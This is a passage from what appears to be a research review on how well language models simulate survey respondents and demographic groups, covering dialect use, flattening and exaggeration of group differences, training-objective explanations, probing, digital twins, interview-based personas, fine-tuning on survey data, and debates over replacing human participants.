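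Models can also produce too little dialect for readers to accept. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers rated nine answers by GPT-4o-mini and one translated by a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, the model's answers averaged 1.1 for how much dialect they contained, and the translation averaged 2.5. The averages were much closer, at 1.4 and 1.8, when the speakers rated whether they would say such a sentence themselves. A single human example is a weak standard, but even correct dialect may not sound like something a particular speaker would say.

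### Dialect that speakers recognise but do not want

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, tested whether speakers of African American English would prefer a chatbot that used it. They took 100 dialogues with characters such as doctors, teachers and shop staff, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrite the chatbot's lines in the dialect at low, medium and high strength. Because the models only translated existing lines, they had little opportunity to add stereotyped content.

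Twelve university students who regularly used the dialect rated the written dialogues. They recognised the dialect and noticed when it became stronger, but they rated the standard English version best on every quality, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The version with the strongest dialect, which averaged more than three respellings per turn to show pronunciation, did worst. Finch and colleagues think the respellings made it seem exaggerated.

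The chatbot was also supposed to be a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. This resembles within-group flattening, because a young man's style stands in for a dialect that people of all ages use.

The result was different when eight students heard the chatbot speak in a synthetic voice based on a recording of an African American speaker. They preferred this voice to a standard American one when the dialect was light, and liked it best when it read standard English. The accent made the chatbot seem more like them even without the dialect grammar used in the written versions.

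The study included few students, and they judged finished dialogues instead of talking to the chatbot themselves. They may also have preferred standard English because they didn't want a doctor to write in dialect, even if the dialect was authentic. When Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans, many wanted chatbots to use standard English in formal settings or to let them choose. They were more open to the dialect in casual settings, such as text messages.

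## Explanations: training text, training objective and post-training

GPT-4o-mini seldom used African American English in life stories but used it far more when a prompt asked for the dialect, so missing training data cannot explain every failure. Researchers have looked for causes in the training text, the training objective, the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, and a weak link between what a model encodes about groups and what it answers.

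### Text by a group and text about it

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to a gap in the training data. Web pages are rarely labelled with their author's race, gender or disability. A recipe by a blind cook may look just like one by a sighted cook, so a model cannot learn from it how blind people write. The word "blind" appears mostly in texts about blindness, whose authors may well be sighted. When a prompt contains the label, the model draws on the texts that contain it.

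If this is right, misportrayal should be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains their clearest cases. White people seldom remark on their own race, while other people may have reason to name it. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing their results, and they did not count who uses these labels online.

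The experiment with names partly tests this explanation. Texts often carry their author's name, so names should be more closely connected than labels to what members of a group write. As expected, using names usually brought the simulated answers for Black men and women closer to the answers those groups gave themselves. Names helped less for White men and women, although White people had been the most consistently misportrayed group on the question about life in America. This test doesn't work for people with impaired vision, because no name signals a disability.

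Text written by a group's own members can also distort a model's portrayal of that group. People sometimes identify themselves online, for example by starting a post with "As a Black woman", but probably mostly when race or gender is relevant. Members would therefore discuss their identity far more in such posts than they do in ordinary life, and a model that learned only from these posts could produce caricature even if outsiders had written none of the text.

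### Does the objective reward the likeliest answer?

The mathematics of cross-entropy, the standard pretraining objective, does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that it causes flattening. They argue that it discourages a wide range of answers because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text.

For each prediction, the cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Suppose 70 percent of a group answer A and 30 percent answer B, and the model gives A a probability of *q*. The average loss is:

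loss = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

If the model gives A a probability of 99 percent, its loss is almost zero when someone answers A but 4.6 when someone answers B. The average loss is lowest at exactly 70 percent, where the slope of the formula, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero. The same holds for any split and any number of options, so the training objective by itself favors predicting the true spread of answers.

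A training objective that counted correct guesses would cause flattening, because a model would score best by always giving the most common answer. Pretraining does not use such an objective, but part of post-training comes closer to one. If developers reward a model for giving the response that raters prefer, and 70 percent of raters prefer the same one, the model gets the most reward by always giving it. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

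Flattening can also arise in other ways under cross-entropy. A model learns the spread of views in its training text, which may be narrower than the spread in the group. Wang and colleagues point out that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet. A model is also trained on little text about small groups, so its predictions for them may rely on patterns from the wider population, which would make groups too similar. And if the software always picks the most likely token, every simulated person will answer A, no matter how accurately the model has learned the 70 percent. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so this last cause does not apply to their main results.

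Their experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because all four models had been trained to follow instructions. Separating them would require testing a base model. The researchers included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that the problems also appear in a model without alignment training. Its developers had removed moralising responses from its training examples but still trained it on the rest.

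### What post-training changes

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of base and post-trained models. The base models were better at emulation. The post-trained models were better at estimation in all but the smallest pair, where the two models were almost level.

Post-trained models also repeated themselves much more. For every two answers to the same question, the researchers measured the share of their combined word pairs that appeared in both. This share averaged 1.4 to 2.0 percent for the base models and 14 to 24 percent for the post-trained ones. Each post-trained model's average was 8 to 14 times that of its base model.

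The base models shrank differences between groups to about 70 percent of their actual size, while the post-trained models doubled them. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups differed most, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. Four of the six groups were political, such as Democrats and very conservative people, so the comparison mainly tests whether the models reproduce political divisions.

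The doubling is weaker evidence of caricature than it seems. The study measured the difference between two groups as the share of one group's answers that would have to change category to match the other's. This share rises when answers bunch together and falls when some answers are random. In the invented parking poll, it is 15 percent for the real groups and 30 percent for the bunched simulation, although the group averages are identical. If 30 percent of every simulated group answered at random, all the differences would shrink to 70 percent of their size. The figures may therefore partly reflect how concentrated or noisy the answers were, rather than what the models had learned about the groups.

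The prompts differed too. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just stated an attribute, for instance "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to generate the response that a person with that attribute would give, which may encourage a typical answer. Between 13 and 21 percent of the base models' answers were unusable.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) got two sets of answers from the same post-trained models, which avoided comparing different kinds of model. They asked three open-weight models to represent people from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. In one condition, they read the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, and in the other, they had the model state a percentage for each option.

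The stated percentages were closer to the real ones, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on the OpinionQA measure, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. Entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, averaged 0.77 for real people, 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer the model itself was most likely to give.

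Stated percentages did better because of their spread, but they were no better overall at identifying a country's most common answer. A model can also score well just by spreading its percentages evenly. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's stated percentages among all the countries and regions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Mongolians' nearly even split of answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found the same problem with letter probabilities.

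Caution cannot explain all of the success at estimation, however. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 14 percent on average, about half the error from giving every option an equal share. This is probably partly because the training text includes reports of opinion polls, which give the percentage of a group that holds a view, though they are poor material for learning how its members speak.

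### Which stage of post-training narrows the answers?

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested the effect of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with the better one marked. They compared five pairs of small open-weight models on tasks about concepts, not opinions. In most pairs, one model was trained to follow instructions and its counterpart had preference training.

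In one task, 150 simulated people each chose a colour for words such as "chalk" and "obligation" twice. Repeating the task separates real differences between people from noise. If one simulated person's two answers for a word differ as much as answers from two different simulated people, the crowd is effectively one person answering at random. Real people agree with themselves more than with each other. They scored 15.82 on a measure of this gap, and every model scored well below that.

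Preference training lowered the score by an average of 0.495. If that estimate is in the same units as the human score, preference training caused only a small part of the shortfall. The study could not test whether the rest existed before instruction training, because the only base model in the set, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers to include.

The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals, but the models' generally did not. Across the two tasks, putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia before the question increased variety more than describing a person's race, gender, age, home town and job. A demographic profile can therefore change a model's answers without making the simulated people differ from one another as real people do.

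### One character playing every part

If the Assistant character in Marks and colleagues' persona selection model plays every other part, a language model could simulate only the people this character can portray. Some evidence for this account comes from models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer the same questions in 275 roles, including consultant, teenager and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main way the roles differed. In all three models, the roles ranged from fantastical characters such as bards to professionals such as reviewers, and the models' default behaviour lay close to the professional end.

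They also ran the role-played texts through the base version of one model and found nearly the same pattern. This suggests that pretraining creates the range of characters and post-training settles the model in one part of that range.

A model's position on this line affects how fully it takes on a role. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 wrote that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers shifted its activations away from the Assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Larger shifts made models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

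A test by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant can influence text the model writes in someone else's voice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. One result would lead to a task the model tends to choose, such as a probability problem, and the other to a task it tends to avoid, such as planning to poison a water supply. In the example they give, the model wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. In most versions of the test, the base model wrote each result about 50 percent of the time. A simulated Kenyan teacher's answers might be skewed in the same way, although few survey questions involve anything so extreme.

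Neither experiment compared a simulated group with real people. The account is also hard to test because it can fit opposite results. Simulated groups should be too similar if the Assistant's own views influence every part it plays, but too different if it plays each group from a stereotype. Boelaert and colleagues also found that models' bias changes direction unpredictably between questions, which one would not expect from a single character with consistent views. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

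Shifting a model's activations could help to distinguish this account from Grief-Albert and colleagues' simpler explanation, that post-training has only made output less random. Moving the model away from the Assistant should bring the spread of a simulated group's answers closer to the real one if the Assistant is what limits the simulation, but should make little difference if the simpler explanation is right.

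### What a model encodes about groups

A model might also encode useful information about groups but make little use of it when answering. Robbani (2026) tested this in *Readable, Faithful, Used* on the base model Mistral-7B, with 169 groups each defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups defined by the same kinds of traits, Robbani measured how far apart their real answers to Pew questions were, and how far apart the model's activations were when it was given prompts stating the two identities. A high correlation between the two sets of distances means that groups with similar opinions also tend to have similar activations.

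Robbani looked at 1,089 places in the model. The best results mostly came from attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. With so many places, the best could look good by luck, so Robbani chose each one using part of the data and scored it on the rest. The table gives these correlations. It also shows how far the model's answers moved when the prompt named a different group, as a percentage of the model's total error.

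| Traits | Correlation with real differences | Movement, base model | Movement, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59 to 0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58 to 0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41 to 0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 to 0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21 to 0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

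Some of the correlation may only reflect similar wording, because labels for neighbouring levels of education or income resemble each other, and so do those groups' opinions. Controlling for similar wording reduced the correlation for education and income at one attention head from 0.67 to 0.35, but most of the other correlations fell much less. The correlation was weakest for race and religion, where it also depended heavily on the prompt wording. At the best head, it was 0.16 with one prompt and 0.45 with another. A second family of models showed the same overall pattern, including the weak result for race and religion.

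The model's answers hardly reflected the information. In the main test, replacing the whole identity brought them only about 0.004 scale steps closer to the new group's real answers, which is less than 2 percent of the model's average error of 0.37.

One reason may be that the arrangement of groups weakens once the prompt includes a survey question. For education and income, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's to see whether the answers would change accordingly. A good internal arrangement did not guarantee an effect on answers. The effect was clearest for race and ideology, where the internal match was among the weakest, though the test used only 12 pairs of groups for each combination of traits.

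Other researchers have tried to read opinions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, using a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict real answers from them. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, report that across 22 demographic groups, probes improved the match with real response distributions by 52 to 66 percent over the models' own answers. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, used probes to forecast six national elections and found them sometimes more effective than the models' output.

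A probe can match real answers better than the model does without having found information about a particular group. Robbani's probe was 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model was, but it had mostly learned how people in general answer. A program that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question came much closer still. For age and party, the program's error was 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the probe and 0.30 for the model. The probe also barely predicted which groups would score higher or lower on a question.

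### Too little movement or too much?

Robbani's results seem to conflict with studies in which a label moves answers too far, such as Bang and colleagues' finding that GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled the gap between parties. Part of the conflict comes from the measures. The 2 percent figure counts only net movement towards the new group's real answers, so a swap that overshot them, or moved some answers the wrong way, could also score near zero. It is also a share of the model's total error, much of which is unrelated to group differences. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in reality but by only 1.7 points in the model. The model's gap was far too small, but at 15 percent of the real one it was larger than the 2 percent figure suggests.

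Which traits are stated also matters. Race and ideology together moved answers about nine times as much as education and income did, and the studies that found exaggerated gaps often stated people's ideology. But this can't fully explain the exaggerated gaps, because combinations that included party without ideology moved answers very little.

Post-training alone does not resolve the conflict either. In the post-trained Mistral, changing the named group shifted answers by an average of 3.9 percent of the error, compared with 3.2 percent in the base model on the same questions. The shifts were also in the right direction more often, with a group's simulated answers closer to its own real answers than to another group's in 64 percent of comparisons. But the average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66.

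How researchers collect answers may matter more. Robbani read only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a label could affect each answer only once. In free text, every word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next. If a label makes the model slightly more likely to begin with a remark about discrimination, the rest of the answer will probably follow that theme. A label that barely changes the probabilities of A and B could therefore still produce a caricature after a few sentences.

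## Attempts to make simulated groups more faithful

Replacing a group label with a name helps only in some cases, and raising the sampling temperature makes answers nonsensical before it makes them realistically varied. Researchers have therefore tried giving the model more information, either in the prompt or through further training. Some methods need no real respondents, while others take hours of each participant's time or draw on years of published surveys.

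### Details that a model makes up

The easiest way to add detail to a profile is to have a model invent it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this on about a million simulated Americans. They started with age, sex, race and state, in combinations taken from census data. Six open-weight models then wrote three more detailed versions. One added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, another also added political party and leisure preferences, and the last was a free-form description.

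When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election, profiles containing only census data came closest to the real result. The more detail the model had written, the further left the vote moved, until the Democrat carried every state. The same drift appeared when one model wrote the personas and another simulated the votes. It also appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. The chat version of Yi-34B leaned right instead, so the direction depends on the model.

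The richer personas were also more cheerful. They often included words such as "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this positive tone helps explain the skewed answers. The skew may also have a simpler cause. When a model fills in a person's party, it largely determines that person's vote before the election question is asked.

### Life stories from a base model

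Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, also used invented people, but had a base model write them without telling it whom to portray. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. The base model answers "Tell me about yourself" until there are about 10,000 life stories.
2. After each story, the model answers demographic questions several times. This gives the story a probability for each age group, race and so on.
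3. Software pairs each real survey participant with the best-fitting story. The fit is the product of the probabilities of the participant's traits, so a story that is 90 percent likely to be a woman's and 50 percent likely to be a pensioner's scores 0.45 for a female pensioner.
4. The software adds the participant's traits to the story, and the model answers the survey.

The study used six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. The table shows the average distance between simulated and real response distributions. For comparison, it includes the better of two short profile formats. The last column shows the distance between random halves of the real participants.

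| Survey topic | Llama 3: profile | Llama 3: story | Mixtral: profile | Mixtral: story | Real halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and food | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama 3, the stories closed only 4 to 14 percent of the gap between the short profile and the real halves. With Mixtral, they made the match worse on two of the three surveys. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18 percent, but the paper gives that figure for carefully matched stories compared with randomly matched ones.

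The stories did not make the simulation fairer either. With the stories, Llama 3's distance from real answers on the medicine and food survey was 0.233 for White people and 0.311 for people of other races, a gap of 0.078. With a question-and-answer profile, the gap was 0.073.

Later work has focused on making the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single opening question with a full interview, and a second model reviews the answers for consistency. *Anamnesis* provides ready-made software for this kind of story.

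### A pilot of 74 people

Survey teams often question a small pilot sample before the main survey. Choi and colleagues treated 74 of the 1,466 participants in their South Korean survey as a pilot and tried to predict the answers of the rest. Participants had rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale.

A pilot can correct a simulation's averages through a method called prediction-powered inference:

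corrected average = *p* + λ(*s* − *s*ₚ)

Here *p* is the pilot participants' real average on a question, *s* is the simulated average for everyone else, and *s*ₚ is the simulated average for the pilot participants. The weight λ is close to zero when simulated answers do not track real ones within the pilot.

The real average rating of the false claims was 2.04. The correction raised the least accurate prompt's estimate from 1.77 to 2.12, but it also raised another prompt's estimate from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the real average. All four estimates ended at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that they came almost entirely from the 74 real people rather than the simulation.

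Choi and colleagues also used the pilot's answers to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They compared a version that wrote its answers as text with one that had an added component for choosing among the answer options. They measured how far each version's distribution of people's ability to tell true claims from false ones was from the real distribution. The distance was 0.63 for the text version and 0.17 for the version with the added component, compared with 0.23 for the best prompt. The way the model gave its answers, which few users of a simulation would see, therefore mattered more than whether it had been fine-tuned.

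The better version looked weaker within political groups than in the full sample, where errors in different groups partly cancelled out. Its distance from the real distribution was between 0.22 and 0.31 for conservatives, independents and liberals. The simulated links between traits and this ability also matched the real ones less closely for conservatives, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.85 overall, where 1 is a perfect match. The conservative score is based on only 215 people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.65.

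These results come from one pilot sample and one training run. The study also does not compare its method with an obvious alternative, estimating the distribution directly from the 74 pilot answers.

### Digital twins built from 500 answers

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's answers to many questions. The best-known public dataset for making them is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). A representative sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in four rounds, which took each person about 2.4 hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and classic psychology experiments.

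In the original test, described in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the twins predicted 88 further answers across 17 tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports their average accuracy as 71.7 percent, or 87.7 percent of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

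In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a much harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. The main model was GPT-4.1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher than other twins.

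| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the hundreds of answers to the demographics improved accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance. It did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen with almost no gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, and full twins might give 3 and 5. Every simulated answer is one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

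The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

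*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) uses the same twins to learn how a new question relates to old ones. It then predicts a real person's answer by applying that relationship to their old answers, rather than using the twin's answer directly. This improved the correlation for all 13 ways of building twins that the study tried, even though most of the twins' own answers were shifted and varied too little.

### Interviews, and what "85 percent accurate" means

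*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans built from two-hour interviews. An AI interviewer asked participants scripted questions about their lives and opinions, along with its own follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games and five experiments, and repeated them all two weeks later.

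The study is best known for finding that its simulations were 85 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and many other papers quote. This figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. In a 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, people gave the same answer to a survey question both times in 79.5 percent of cases, and simulations based on interviews matched a person's first answer in 69.4 percent, which gives a ratio of 87 percent. Applying the same division to the study's other results shows how much better it makes the simulations look.

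| Source of the answer | Exact matches | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that ignores who the person is already scores 75 percent. A simulation can also score higher than people's own consistency. Someone who gives answer A nine times in ten will agree with themselves 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always predicts A will match their answer 90 percent of the time.

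However, the improvement over demographics is real. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview and withheld each answer the model had to predict. When they deleted a random 80 percent of the interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it.

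The simulations became fairer for some groups but not others. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most and least accurately simulated groups.

| Groups compared by | Demographic simulation | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | not given |

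Interviews alone did not significantly reduce the gap by ideology, and they increased the gap by race by 1.8 points. Gaps by gender were below one point throughout.

Neither interviews nor survey answers improved predictions in the economic games, in which people divided real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with all the data, while always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind.

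### Training on how whole groups answered

Fine-tuning can also use published survey results, which need no new participants. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 Pew questions with the response distributions of 22 American groups. They call the dataset SubPOP. In training, the model sees a group and a question, and the researchers compare its probabilities for the answer letters with the group's real percentages:

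loss = sum over all answers of *h* × ln(*h*/*m*)

Here *h* is the share of the group that gave an answer and *m* is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. It differs from the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so it also favours the true spread of answers. This training differs from pretraining in its data, which links every answer to a group, as web text rarely does.

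Suh and colleagues tested four base models on Pew topics absent from the training data and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Lower distances are better.

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt for each model | 0.138 to 0.173 | 0.160 to 0.206 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.096 to 0.121 |
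| Real people, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 32 to 40 percent on the Pew topics and by 34 to 42 percent on the unfamiliar survey. The abstract's figure of "up to 46%" is higher than the paper's table supports. The remaining errors were somewhat larger on the unfamiliar survey, but so was the error from assuming equal shares, so the models performed nearly as well relative to that baseline.

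The gains extended to age groups, which were not in the training data. For these groups, fine-tuning closed 45 percent of the gap between prompting and resampled real people, compared with 47 percent for groups in the training data.

Such gains could come just from learning how Americans in general answer polls, so Suh and colleagues also tested whether the model responded to group labels. They prompted the model with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at another. Real people's opinions differ more the further apart two levels are. The base model did not show this pattern, but the fine-tuned model did, even though it was trained on only two of the six levels. Suh and colleagues do not report how much of the total improvement came from responding to labels.

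More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the gain, and the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one model's distance down to 0.07, still more than double that of real people. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) presents a method meant to require less data by training the model on how answers shift from one group to another. Choi and colleagues report that it reduced the real data required by 53 to 69 percent.

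### Which gains reach new questions

Averages are usually easier to get right than spread. When Bafna and colleagues tested their method on the previous year's Baltimore survey, the correlation between predicted and real values was 0.76 for the questions' averages and 0.52 for their variances. Park and colleagues' combined prompts cut the typical error in an average from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

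Those prompts also widened the spread of answers across the whole sample, from 70 to 87 percent of the real standard deviation. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among real people. The squared correlation is roughly the share of variance that ideology accounts for. Combined with the overall spread, it suggests that the variance among simulated people of the same ideology rose from about 35 to 70 percent of the real figure. Detailed information about individuals therefore seems to reduce both the flattening within groups and the exaggeration of political differences, without removing either.

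Fine-tuning can go further when real answers to the same questions are available. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that after about 3,000 training examples, the variety of four models' answers to three opinion surveys came within 10 percent of the human level, though training on fewer examples made one model worse. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on other participants' interviews and answers, and it distorted averages, spread and the links between answers less than Claude Opus 5.5 did. The same training achieved much less with demographics alone. Neither result shows how well fine-tuning would work for a question nobody has answered yet.

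For new questions, SubPOP has the best evidence of predicting whole distributions of answers more accurately, and some evidence of better reproducing differences between groups. The content of the training data seems to matter, since cultural fine-tuning on national answers did not separate groups within Germany and Mexico any better. Rich prompts help more when the new question is closer to what people have already said. They helped a lot with social attitudes after an interview about life and society, a little in Peng and colleagues' varied new studies, and not at all in the economic games.

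Commercial polling may follow the same pattern. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a business interest in real respondents.

Newer models are not reliably more faithful. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave models real people's survey answers and found that the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of three measures. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given only demographics, narrowed the spread of answers much less than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

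## When simulated respondents can be used in research

Interviews and fine-tuning make simulated respondents more accurate, but no method has made them reliable on questions that nobody has answered yet. Researchers disagree about how to use them in the meantime. Some expect simulations to replace human participants in many studies. Others would use them only alongside people, for instance to test a questionnaire before sending it out. Still others don't accept simulated answers as evidence about public opinion at all.

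### Replace, supplement or refuse

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for developing simulations whose data researchers could use as if it came from people. They name five obstacles, all of which they consider solvable: answers that are too uniform, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, inner workings unlike a human's, and unreliability outside well-studied questions. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration. Later, they expect researchers to run complete studies without people when recruiting them costs too much or when a human study is impossible, such as a trial of a national policy.

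Some of their best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. In these experiments, different participants see different messages, and the researcher compares their answers. GPT-4's predictions scored 91 percent on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, and ordinary people's scored 84 percent. But Anthis and colleagues point out that accuracy fell substantially for effects within particular groups. They also note that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the results that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a scientist would most want to know in advance.

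The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues against replacing human participants with language models. Lin (2024) describes six fallacies behind the idea in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. Several concern the mind, including Lin's arguments that predicting words is not human intelligence, that a model has no beliefs or feelings to report, and that matching people's answers does not show that a model reached them in the same way. These points matter more to a psychologist who studies how people think than to a pollster, who needs only the right answers.

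Two of Lin's other points apply to pollsters too. Developers build models to be more accurate and helpful than an average person, so pollsters have no reason to expect average answers from them. And researchers can trust simulated answers only after checking them against real ones, which requires collecting the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

The two sides recommend much the same thing today, since Lin also accepts simulations for role-play and for trying out hypotheses, provided that researchers check the results against people. They disagree about whether researchers who have checked a simulation successfully on some questions can skip human respondents on others. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position, asking researchers to state what they have validated and to limit their claims to that.

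The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne excludes polls that contain simulated answers, even if they also include real interviews. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives the democratic reason that a poll is a way of asking citizens what they think, whereas a simulation predicts what they would say. Its statistical reason is that 50,000 simulated respondents hold no more information about the public than 500, because all of them come from the same model. Averaging real polls works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. Simulations that draw on similar text and similar past polls probably make the same mistakes.

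The first reason depends on whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast, a question Recht (2026) raises about polling in general in *Frontiers in Making up People*. Someone who only wants to forecast an election has no duty to interview anybody, and can judge a simulation by its accuracy. So far, simulations have not been more accurate than polls. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated data typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 percentage points in 14 Senate races in November 2026, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells access to real respondents, so it had an interest in this result. But elections should be an easy case for a model, because so much has been written about how Americans vote.

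### What a validation has to show

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues examine the practice of showing that a model matches people on some questions and then using it in place of people on others. They draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which this is safe.

First, the model's training data must not include the test questions or others from the same pool. If it does, the model may be repeating published results, and the test will overstate how well it does on new questions. Developers of the largest commercial models do not publish their training data, so a researcher has to use a model with open training data or study something that happened after training ended.

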